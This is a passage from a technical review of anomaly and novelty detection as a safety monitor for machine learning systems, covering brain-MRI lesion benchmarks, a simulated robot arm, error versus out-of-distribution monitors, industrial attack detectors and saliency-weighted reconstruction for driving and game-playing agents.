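In brain scans, researchers can compare detectors on real lesions and also vary size and contrast separately. The scans are three-dimensional grids of small cubes called voxels, and specialists outline the lesions by hand. The usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the detector's outline and the specialist's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. It is 1 for a perfect match and equals the F1 score over voxels.

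*Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (Baur, Denner and colleagues, 2020) compared reconstruction-based detectors trained on scans of 110 healthy people. *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2021) then tested a method with no learning on FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which lesions usually look bright. The method evened out the contrast, flagged every voxel above a brightness threshold and discarded groups of fewer than 20 voxels.

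On two collections of multiple sclerosis scans, the threshold had Dice scores of 0.374 and 0.431, while the best learned models scored 0.333 and 0.342. A newer model that combined an autoencoder with transformers did slightly better than the threshold on brain tumours, at 0.759 against 0.738, but worse on multiple sclerosis, at 0.465 against 0.613. The comparison is not exact, because Meissen and colleagues took the other methods' scores from published papers, and the data and processing differed somewhat. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) later supported the main point with a shared benchmark, in which brightness thresholding had the second-best Dice score for tumours in FLAIR scans, ahead of methods based on diffusion models.

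These results suggest that the learned models were mostly finding bright spots. Extra processing helped some of them do this. For multiple sclerosis, Baur and colleagues kept only the voxels that were brighter than in the model's reconstruction, because these lesions are bright in FLAIR scans. They also smoothed the error maps with a median filter five voxels wide, which can erase a small isolated lesion. Neither step would help detect a disease such as Alzheimer's, in which parts of the brain shrink.

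Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, tested the effect of contrast. They painted a disc with a radius of 20 pixels into slices from healthy brain scans, varying its brightness from 0 to 1. They used a blurred version of the healthy slice as the reconstruction, to imitate an autoencoder that removes the disc but copies the rest imperfectly.

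Even slight blurring sharply reduced average precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that includes the brain's average brightness of about 0.45. A disc of brightness 0.50 over tissue of brightness 0.45 produces an error of about 0.05, while blurring at the edge of a normal structure can easily produce an error of 0.10. The program therefore ranks the normal edge as more anomalous. The discs were all the same size, so contrast alone caused the poorer detection.

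Giving the disc a texture by shuffling all the pixels inside it, which destroys the anatomy, produced about the same result as filling it with uniform grey. Pushing the tissue outwards from the centre of the disc or pulling it inwards made detection worse still. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing misplaced parts, since the tissue is normal but in the wrong place. Trained autoencoders had the same weakness at medium brightness, and the models that copied healthy brains best tended to do worse because they also copied the disc.

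Adding noise to the training images can reduce this copying. In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders to remove artificial noise from normal images. Noise that varied from pixel to pixel gave poor results, but coarser, blotchy noise let a simple autoencoder match or outperform more complex methods. Similar noise settings worked for tumours in MRI and for bleeding, strokes and tumours in CT scans.

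### Small lesions

Small lesions remain difficult to detect in larger benchmarks. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 healthy scans for each of two MRI types. The Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65. Both reconstruction-based and feature-based detectors did worse on small lesions. The feature-based detectors had trouble with them consistently, but did better on scans from unfamiliar scanners. Among stroke patients, total lesion volume affected the scores more than the scanner did. The review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) reports Dice scores that are typically 0.6 to 0.8 for large lesions but often below 0.3 for small or scattered ones.

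A detector can find a small lesion and still get a low Dice score. Suppose it draws the outline of a cube-shaped lesion one voxel too far out on every side. If the lesion is 20 voxels wide, the Dice score is 0.86. If it is 5 voxels wide, the same mistake gives 0.53.

Counting lesions avoids this problem. In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) tested three reconstruction-based detectors and one feature-based detector on scans of 312 tumour patients, counting 472 separate lesions of at least 50 cubic millimetres. With thresholds set on other patients' scans, the reconstruction-based detectors found 92% to 100% of the large lesions but only 4% to 7% of the small ones, at most 12 out of 165. Across all sizes, the reconstruction-based detectors found 61% to 67% of lesions and the feature-based detector found 21%. The three reconstruction-based detectors missed mostly the same lesions,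 so combining them would probably not have helped much.

Volume almost completely separated the lesions the detectors found from those they missed. Contrast had a clear additional effect for only one of the three detectors. These results seem to conflict with the experiment on painted discs because that experiment kept size fixed and varied brightness over its whole range. Real tumours vary greatly in size and are often bright in the T2 scans these detectors used, so size could matter more.

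Many of the missed lesions did affect the score. Of the lesions each reconstruction-based detector missed, 123 to 137 scored above the median for healthy tissue in the same brain, and only 9 to 17 did not. This is weak evidence, though, because half of all healthy voxels also score above the median.

A detector's Dice score, the usual measure, can rise even as the detector misses more small lesions. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested a common clean-up step that removes weak or isolated flagged areas, comparing results at an equal volume of false positives. The Dice scores of all three reconstruction-based detectors rose, but each found fewer lesions, and one no longer found any small ones. An engineer choosing settings by Dice score alone would have accepted this step.

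The researchers also found that detectors can raise correct alarms partly for an irrelevant reason, a possibility that PatchCore's road results left open. Tumours tend to appear in the large slices through the middle of the brain, so a score that measured only how much brain a slice contained could distinguish slices with tumours from slices without them, with an AUROC of 0.884. The reconstruction-based detectors scored only slightly higher, at 0.887 to 0.907. These detectors did respond to the tumours, because their results became much worse when the researchers replaced a patient's anomaly map with another patient's. But the AUROC for whole slices couldn't show how much of their success came from the tumours.

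These newer detectors no longer lose to a simple threshold as the older ones did. On T2 scans, all four had higher Dice scores than a brightness threshold, and the three reconstruction-based ones led by at least 0.28. Even a threshold applied to FLAIR scans, which the models never received, didn't have a higher Dice score than those three. The improvement has mainly been on large lesions.

### Missing and malformed structures

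The brain scans discussed so far mostly contain something extra, such as a tumour. *Simple Baselines for Fetal Brain Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes disorders in which a structure is absent or has the wrong shape. Its test set has 606 normal fetal brain scans and 110 abnormal ones. In 23 of the abnormal scans, the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, has not formed. Another 22 show Dandy–Walker malformation, with an underdeveloped cerebellum and an enlarged fluid space at the back of the skull. The other 65 show bleeding.

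Their own detector, FetalBUAD, learns from normal scans to estimate the age of the whole brain and the apparent age of each voxel. It then looks for regions whose apparent age doesn't match the rest of the brain, giving more weight to regions where the estimate is uncertain. It doesn't use pixel reconstruction or distance in features. The table gives the AUROC for separating each disorder from normal scans. Yang and colleagues group STFPM with the reconstruction methods, but it compares features from two networks.

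| Detector | What it compares | Absent corpus callosum | Dandy–Walker malformation | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Pixels | 0.751 | 0.886 | 0.686 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Pixels | 0.613 | 0.643 | 0.632 |
| IterMask3D | Pixels | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.895 |
| STFPM | Features | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.636 |
| FetalBUAD | Apparent age | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.876 |

FetalBUAD did slightly better than IterMask3D, the best reconstruction-based detector, on absent and malformed structures, and slightly worse on bleeding. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because bleeding changes the brightness of the tissue, which reconstruction can easily pick up. The differences are small, with overlapping confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence for this explanation. Other results don't fit it well either, since the plain autoencoder detected Dandy–Walker malformation much better than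 bleeding, and even IterMask3D had its lowest AUROC on bleeding.

Size may be one reason, since an enlarged fluid space takes up many voxels while bleeding can be confined to a small area. A missing large structure probably also changes the tissue around it, which gives a detector more to respond to than a piece missing from a wall plug. How hard a missing part is to detect therefore depends on how much of the image changes with it and whether the detector has learned what should be there.

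FetalBUAD learns some of this from anatomical labels, because it is also trained to outline the parts of the brain. Without that task, its AUROC for all three disorders together fell from 0.905 to 0.829, the largest drop from any change tested. The labels came from a separate, publicly available segmentation model, so the detector relies on outside knowledge of anatomy, much as the good results on LostAndFound relied on the road mask.

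## Judging a detector by hazards caught instead of novelty found

The tests on road scenes, factory products and brain scans measured whether detectors found a change. None included a controller that could do harm, so they mainly tested premise C, that the score responds to the difference that matters. Engineers need a running controller to test the other premises: that the controller is safe on familiar inputs (A), that it does harm only on unfamiliar ones (B), and that an alarm leaves enough time for a fallback (D).

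### A robot arm that drops its box

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in simulation. A robot arm had to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target. Its policy had been trained by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. At each step the policy received 25 numbers giving the target and the positions and movements of the gripper and the box, then chose the gripper's next movement. A drop counted as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

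Haider and colleagues froze the policy and ran it 100 times in the training environment and 100 times in each of five altered ones. They then replayed every run that ended in a dangerous drop, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the drop no longer happened. From this they learned how many drops were preventable and how much warning time the fallback needed.

| Environment | Successes | Dangerous drops | Preventable drops | Average warning needed (steps) |
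|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moves at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

Premise A held in this test, although a hundred runs without a dangerous drop are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. All the dangerous drops happened in altered environments, as premise B requires. But 302 of the 500 altered runs had no dangerous drop. A detector that recognised every alteration would raise an alarm in all 302, so its false alarm rate on harmless altered runs would be 100%.

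*Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Haider and colleagues worked, says novelty detection assumes that "everything new is dangerous". Its example is a robot that has learned to stack cubes. A larger cube would be new but manageable, while the robot wouldn't know how to handle a sphere. In the later experiment, the larger box caused 52 dangerous drops and the sphere 36. The tasks differ, but the result suggests that people can't reliably guess which novelties are harmless without running the controller.

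The experiment compared three detectors. The first measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data. The second uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, to predict upcoming states, and measures the prediction error. The third, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and also measures the prediction error.

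The usual evaluation counts every step in an altered environment as positive and every step in the training environment as negative. The detectors had average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. These figures include the steps after a box has been dropped, so a detector also scores well by recognising a box already on the floor.

The researchers then set each threshold so that 99% of the steps in separate ordinary runs raised no alarm. An alarm counted as correct only if it came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent the drop. The next table compares the two evaluations and gives a range where it combines the three detectors. The false alarm rate is the share of altered runs without a dangerous drop that still raised an alarm, so it includes alarms caused by harmless novelty.

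| Alteration | AUROC for the alteration | Timely recall, nearest state | Timely recall, LSTM | Timely recall, PEDM | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Heavier box | 0.76–0.78 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.40–0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97–0.98 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.73–0.83 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.52–0.86 |
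| Moving box | 0.95–0.98 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.89–0.90 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81–0.85 |

Recall for the moving box is low mainly because the fallback, stopping the arm, could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, however early the alarm came. The published recall figures are consistent with counting all 68 drops, so even a perfect detector would have reached only 0.40. The LSTM's alarm came in time for about 22 of the 27 preventable drops, so a better fallback would help more here than a better detector.

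With the heavy box, stopping the arm could have prevented all 30 drops, but the detectors' alarms came in time for only 3, 4 and 13 of them. The detectors received 25 state values and no image, so pixel salience can't be the cause. None of those values is the box's weight, and a heavy box on the table has the same position and speed as a normal one. The difference appears only when the arm tries to move it. PEDM did best, probably because it compares the box's movement with the action that should have caused it, but its alarm still came too late or not at all in 17 cases. D can therefore fail even when the score responds to exactly the right difference, as C requires.

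Only correct alarms have to meet a deadline, so the false alarm rates aren't directly comparable with the recall figures, though they look worse than chance beside them. The threshold also applies to single steps. If a run has 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of an alarm, about 40% of ordinary runs will have at least one. Real scores are correlated from step to step, which lowers that figure. Haider and colleagues don't report the alarm rate for ordinary runs, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms came from harmless novelty and how many from a threshold that was too low for a whole run.

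### Detecting the model's errors instead

If much novelty is harmless, a monitor could look for the model's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues argue for this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They write Ω(x) for the correct answer to an input x and f(x) for the model's answer, and define the model's scope as the inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect out-of-model-scope (OMS) detector raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside this set. Its alarms depend on the model, so retraining changes which alarms are correct. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector depends only on the training distribution, so it would raise the same alarms for a good model as for a bad one.

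To find out how much the difference matters, the researchers combined each of three collections of familiar images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three contained familiar images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make a model fail. Testing two neural networks on each combination made 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and compare its output with the networks' errors.

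For new kinds of object, a perfect OOD detector's precision was always 1, because a network can't correctly classify an object whose class isn't among its outputs, so it was wrong every time the alarm went off. But the median recall was below 0.93, because the networks also misclassified familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector never flags. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks. Precision fell too, because the networks often classified those images correctly.

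The recall figure depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose that a share q of all inputs is novel, that the model is wrong on all of those, and that it is wrong on a share e of the familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector then has a recall of

q / (q + (1 − q)e)

for the model's errors. If half the inputs are novel and e is 5%, the recall is 95%. If only one input in a hundred is novel, it drops to 17%, because most of the errors now happen on familiar inputs. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and novel images can therefore hide a failure of premises A and B that would dominate in ordinary use, as with driving models that fail in familiar weather.

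The criterion also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when an image's features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. It was clearly the best at catching errors but not at catching OOD images. They improved it by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified, since those are poor examples of safe inputs. This raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68.

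*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at detecting failures. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out that the usual scoring penalises a detector for flagging a familiar image that the model misclassifies, even though a user would want that warning.

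Li and colleagues object to common OOD detectors for almost the opposite reason. Detectors based on a classifier's features or confidence measure whether an input produces unusual features or a low-confidence prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution. This could be an advantage for a safety monitor if unusual features and low-confidence predictions tend to accompany mistakes.

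### The reply: nobody can label the unknown

Finding all of a model's errors requires knowing the correct answer for every input, so Dario, Guérin and colleagues call the definition of the model's scope "purely theoretical". Engineers can count errors on a labelled test set, but not on inputs nobody has thought of, and a monitor that does well on known errors may miss new kinds. A novelty detector, by contrast, needs only ordinary inputs for training.

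The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives this reply some support. Besides the OOD monitor based on simple image properties, they tested an error monitor, which checks whether the network's last layer behaves as it did during correct detections. They also ran both monitors on images with artificial noise, fog, blur and brightness changes. The table's figures are percentages of the images in each row.

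| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct results rejected by OOD monitor | Errors caught by error monitor | Correct results rejected by error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

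On ordinary images the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the OOD monitor rejected more than twice as many correct results. With strong noise, the error monitor missed nearly all the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal activity it relied on. The OOD monitor caught them all by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything is reasonable if such noise is rare and the aircraft can land another way, but it doesn't show which results are wrong. With medium frosted blur, both monitors missed most of the errors. Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first and the error monitor on whatever it accepts.

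The two positions are closer than they seem, because Guérin and colleagues present OMS detection as a way of evaluating monitors, not a type of monitor, and recommend including OOD images in the tests. Engineers can stage a novelty, run the model and label the result, but the measured recall then applies only to the kinds of novelty they staged. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, since their five alterations were, strictly speaking, no longer unknown once they had defined them.

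### From errors to accidents

A monitor can catch most errors and still prevent few accidents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), measures a monitor's effect on the whole system with three quantities: the harm it prevents (safety gain), the harm that remains (residual hazard), and the useful operation lost (availability cost). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor.

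One of their tests used a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image, for example with smoke or sun flare. The monitor checked the image's contrast and looked for implausible jumps in the detected objects, and any alarm stopped the car. Judged frame by frame, it caught about three quarters of the frames with detection errors and raised a false alarm on only 6.5% of all frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car spent 80% less time driving, because a single false alarm ended the run. Accidents happened in 15% of the runs, or about eight, so the estimate that the monitor could prevent half of them is rough. The result is also too favourable because the simulated car stopped instantly, whereas a real car needs a warning early enough to brake.

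In another test, a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. The monitor rejected candidate areas that appeared to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard across candidate areas, but only about a third when the researchers compared the landing places the drone finally chose with and without it. False alarms were sometimes dangerous because rejecting a safe area could leave the drone with a worse one.

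### An evaluation procedure

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulation studies that play the same scenarios with and without the monitor and record both the harm avoided and the needless interventions. Combined with the lessons from the robot arm, this suggests a procedure for judging a novelty detector:

1. Freeze the controller and the fallback. Stage every type of hazard that the safety analysis names, and record which runs end in harm.
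2. Pair each dangerous input with a copy that differs only in the critical feature.
3. For each dangerous change, make a harmless change of equal salience.
4. Set the threshold to a fixed false alarm rate on harmless inputs, including novel ones, and report recall separately for each type of hazard.
5. Replay the dangerous runs to find the last moment at which the fallback works, and count only the alarms that come before it.

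Pairing matters because a detector can appear to work when it is responding to something else. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors on agents in six simulated environments. Many scores drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong. If a fault starts a third of the way through and researchers compare the scores before and after, the drift looks like detection. Eight of the 15 detectors seemed to detect faults in runs that had none.

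The remedy is to compare each faulty run, at each time step, with a clean run that has the same random seed. In earlier tests with *OOD-RL-Bench*, this comparison lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. The pairing is less exact when a fault changes the agent's behaviour, because the two runs then diverge and the score also reflects the consequences of the fault. Pairs of simulated images avoid this problem because they can be identical except for the critical object.

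The harmless changes test whether a detector responds to anything beyond salience. In the earlier video game example, removing the ball changes the frame by a mean squared difference of about 0.0006, and so does brightening the whole frame by 0.024. Removing four white pixels from the score display would be a closer match, because the size and contrast of the change would also be the same. For a road, the test could compare a mattress in the lane with the same mattress on the verge, at the same apparent size. If the detector gives both frames similar scores, those scores can't be used to tell which one requires braking.

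Faults with the same severity setting may not be equally dangerous. Mittag and colleagues chose their severity levels before running any detector, so they couldn't favour levels that suited their own method. But they measured severity by how much a fault altered the data or the executed actions, not by the harm it caused. Their best average AUROC, 0.958, covers only the four faults that met their criteria in all six environments. It leaves out delayed observations and changes that occur only with certain actions, which had been the hardest faults to detect in *OOD-RL-Bench*, because each failed to meet the criteria in four environments.

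A test needs separate recall figures because good results on common, easy cases can hide failures on rare, difficult ones. Suppose a test contains 950 conspicuous but harmless novelties and 50 small hazards. A detector that catches 98% of the harmless novelties and 20% of the hazards raises 931 alarms for harmless inputs and 10 for hazards. Its overall recall for novel inputs is 94.1%, and would still be 93.1% if it missed every hazard. With only 50 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from about 11% to 33%. A test therefore needs enough examples of each hazard, even if that hazard is rare in practice.

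The same problem occurs in real benchmarks. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined a detector for attacks on industrial plants. Its AUROC was 0.89 for all attack readings combined but ranged from 0.25 to 0.999 for the 50 individual attacks. The combined figure weights each attack by its duration, so a short attack hardly affects the figure, even if that attack is the most harmful.

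Every detector in the comparison should have the same false alarm limit. How strict the limit should be depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms. The limit should be set over a meaningful unit, such as a run or an hour of driving, because a low rate per step can add up to many interruptions.

Improving the AUROC can reduce lead time. Mittag and colleagues averaged their score over the latest 20 steps, which raised the AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity compared with scoring single steps. But an average responds more slowly to a sudden change. On the robot arm, where the alarm had to come about 10 to 20 steps before the drop, that delay could cancel the benefit. Delay is usually measured from the start of the fault to the alarm, but that isn't enough to tell whether the alarm came in time, because some faults cause harm much sooner than others.

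### Finding where the evidence disappears

Engineers can't tell from a low recall what to repair. Shi and colleagues developed a workflow for finding out, and applied it to five detectors on recordings from three industrial test systems (SWaT, WADI and HAI). Detectors of this kind calculate a residual, usually the differences between predicted and actual sensor readings, then turn it into a score and compare the score with a threshold. Evidence of an attack can be lost at any of these stages.

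The workflow first measures how unusual each residual r is:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, calculated on residuals instead of image features. The reference values μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residuals during normal operation. If these values are correct and the residual has p components, e averages p/2 on normal readings.

Engineers then check whether the reference still describes normal operation. They take the median of e for each hour, take the median of those hourly values, and divide it by p/2. Shi and colleagues keep the reference if the result is below 3 and consider updating it above 10. This check needs no labelled attacks. The next comparison, which does need labels, is the AUROC of e for separating attacks from normal readings. Finally, the engineers keep the residuals fixed and change only the scoring rule or the threshold.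 Three of the 15 combinations of detector and recordings illustrate different results:

| Detector and recordings | Result of the comparisons | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| GDN on WADI | Updating the reference raised the AUROC from 0.450 to 0.785 | Outdated reference |
| TranAD on SWaT | The AUROC stayed below 0.43 with every reference tried | Little evidence of attacks in e |
| NSIBF on SWaT | The AUROC was already 0.836, but the alarm went off on 80% of normal readings; a threshold based on recent hours reduced this to 3.3% and caught 71% of attack readings | Threshold |

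Updating a reference can also do harm, because a long attack can become part of what the detector treats as normal. On SWaT, which contains a ten-hour attack, an update lowered another detector's AUROC from 0.887 to 0.518. The same attack explains part of TranAD's poor result. Across all 15 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere, and 0.809 with updates only where the check recommended them. The check used complete recordings, so an operator could not have applied it in the same way during an attack. It also worked badly on short batches from a chemical plant, where only 5 of 17 recommended updates helped and 8 made detection worse.

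Improving a model of normal operation can make it worse at detecting attacks. Shi and colleagues modified GDN so that its prediction error on normal HAI readings fell by 27%. Its average precision for attacks rose from 0.573 to 0.593 when they kept the original reference, but fell to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference for the modified model. Someone who looked only at the prediction error would have expected better detection in both cases.

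A better ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable threshold either. On HAI, e had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.842 for GDN's usual score. But when the researchers set both thresholds for a false alarm rate of 0.5% on normal readings, the rate in the test was 2.19% for e and 0.51% for the usual score.

The workflow starts with the residual, so it can miss problems that arose earlier. The residual may also contain useful information even when e has a low AUROC, because summing can dilute a single important difference. Engineers could test this by training a classifier on residuals from staged hazards, much as Li and colleagues trained an oracle on image features. If the classifier separates hazards from harmless cases, the problem lies in the score. If it doesn't, they can repeat the test on the raw inputs. For the heavy box, a classifier trained on the raw inputs would also fail until the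 arm began to lift, because none of the 25 numbers depends on the weight before then. No score calculated from those inputs could give an earlier warning, so the remedy would be a scale under the table or a cautious trial lift.

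## Weighting the input by what the controller uses

A novelty score can miss a hazard because errors in the affected pixels count for too little. One family of remedies weights each pixel's error by how strongly the controller's output depends on that pixel. The extra error term that improved the Pong world models worked only because someone had marked the ball's pixels, but a program can calculate these weights for every image without any marking.

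### The weighted error

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained variational autoencoders on frames from Atari games in this way. If π(x) is the controller's output for the image x, the weight of pixel i is

w_i = |∂π/∂x_i| / (|∂π/∂x₁| + … + |∂π/∂xₙ|)

and the weighted error is

E_w = w₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

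The derivative measures how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The weights add up to 1, and if they are all equal, the formula gives the ordinary mean squared error. Researchers call a picture of these weights a saliency map. "Saliency" here means a pixel's effect on the output, not its size, contrast or texture.

In the earlier example, a white ball covered four of 7,056 pixels, and leaving it out of the copy added less error than a harmless brightness shift. Suppose the ball's pixels now have 20% of the total weight because the player's next move depends on them. Leaving out the ball then adds 0.2 × 1² = 0.2 to the weighted error. The brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount, so it still adds 0.0025, and the missing ball now adds 80 times as much error. The missing ball would add more error than the shift at any weight above 0.25%, which is only about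 four times the weight the ball would have if all pixels counted equally.

To find out whether the copies kept what mattered, Rupprecht and colleagues had trained agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. They tested an ordinary autoencoder, one trained with the weighted error, and one trained with a fuller loss:

L = E_w + η‖A(x) − A(x̂)‖² + λ × KL

Here A is the agent's output, such as its estimate of how good each move is, so the second term penalises copies that make the agent respond differently. The last term is the usual penalty on a variational autoencoder's codes. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

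| What the agent played from | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Ordinary copies | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Copies trained with the weighted error alone | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Copies trained with the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the weighted error recovered just over half of the lost points, and the full loss recovered the rest. Rupprecht and colleagues say the agent did poorly with ordinary copies because the ball makes up a tiny share of the total error. The method helped much less in Q*bert, where even the full loss left the agent with less than half its normal score.

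The test contained no novel frames and raised no alarms, so these results concern reconstruction, not novelty detection. A model that has learned to reconstruct the ball accurately might do so even when the ball is in an impossible place, and the weighted error would then be close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that novelty is more informative when combined with an estimate of what the controller uses. *NoveltyGate* (2026) describes a way to save computation in robots by processing only selected parts of the input exactly. In an exploratory test on 30 observations, the average deviation was 1.64 when parts were selected by novelty, 1.57 when they were selected by an estimate of what the robot's policy uses, and 1.31 when they were selected by the product of the two. When the estimate came from images of a different run of the same task, the product did no better than novelty alone, so the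 estimate had to fit the current scene. However, the method only selects which parts to process exactly, and a score that works well for that may not work well as an alarm.

### Derivatives or larger changes

A derivative describes the effect of very small changes, so weights based on it can be misleading. If a car is already braking as hard as it can, slightly altering the obstacle in the image may not change the braking. The obstacle then gets a low weight, even though removing it from the image would make the controller release the brakes.

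Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, avoid this by making larger changes. They cover one small square of the image at a time and record how much the controller's action changes. For each pixel, they average the changes from all the squares that include it, then rescale the result to a number ψ between 0 and 1. The pixel's weight is

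w = w_low + (w_high − w_low) × ψ

When w_low is above zero, even pixels that don't affect the action keep some weight. Geng and colleagues used these weights to train a model that generates the image the camera would record in a given physical state, so that they could verify a controller's behaviour mathematically. They did not use the weights to detect novelty. A detector that used them would have to run the controller once for every position of the square, which could be too slow for live video.

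### Saliency maps as the detector's input

Several detectors for driving replace the camera image with the saliency map rather than multiplying pixel errors by the map. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, used a network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image. For each image, a method called VisualBackProp combines the activity of the network's layers into a map of the pixels that contributed most to the prediction. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the training images' maps, and the detector raises an alarm if the autoencoder reconstructs a new map badly. Cloud shapes and the colours of shop signs should mostly disappear from the maps, because they shouldn't affect steering.

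The method depends on the saliency map reflecting what the network has learned, which isn't guaranteed. Rupprecht and colleagues cite research in which saliency methods produced believable maps even for networks with random weights. Chen and colleagues checked whether their maps reflected learning by training a second network on random steering angles. In their example, only the network trained on real angles produced a map that picked out the edge of the road.

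They then trained the detector on images of public roads in California and tested it on 500 images from those roads and 500 from an indoor track for model cars. The average structural similarity between the maps and their copies was about 0.7 for the roads and almost 0 for the track, and the detector classed every track image as novel. Using ordinary images and mean squared error separated the two groups less well. Replacing the images with maps improved the separation, and switching to structural similarity improved it further.

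This was an easy test, since a public road and an indoor track differ in almost every way. The gap was smaller when the novel images were road images with added noise, because the lane markings were still visible. Chen and colleagues say they don't try to determine whether the steering output is correct.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained one network to predict steering errors from saliency maps and another to predict them from camera images. At steering angles up to 30°, the network using maps caught 42% of the errors larger than five degrees, compared with 18% for the network using images. At 60° to 90°, both caught 68%. Maps therefore seem to make some errors easier to predict, but the study gives no false alarm rates. Unlike a novelty detector, the predictors also had to be trained on known errors.

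Chen, Yoon and Shao took a similar step in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Their later detector predicts the steering error from the saliency map and the activity in one of the steering network's last layers. They trained it on both adversarial and ordinary images. They report that it detects a wider range of novel scenes than earlier methods, but they don't guarantee that it detects all of them.

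### Attention maps and reconstruction error on a simulated track

The most useful comparison is between two detectors for the same simulated car. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which scores camera images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It sets its alarm threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the errors from ordinary driving. In the paper's tests, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its false alarm rate was 1% in ordinary driving, which doesn't count false alarms in unfamiliar but harmless conditions.

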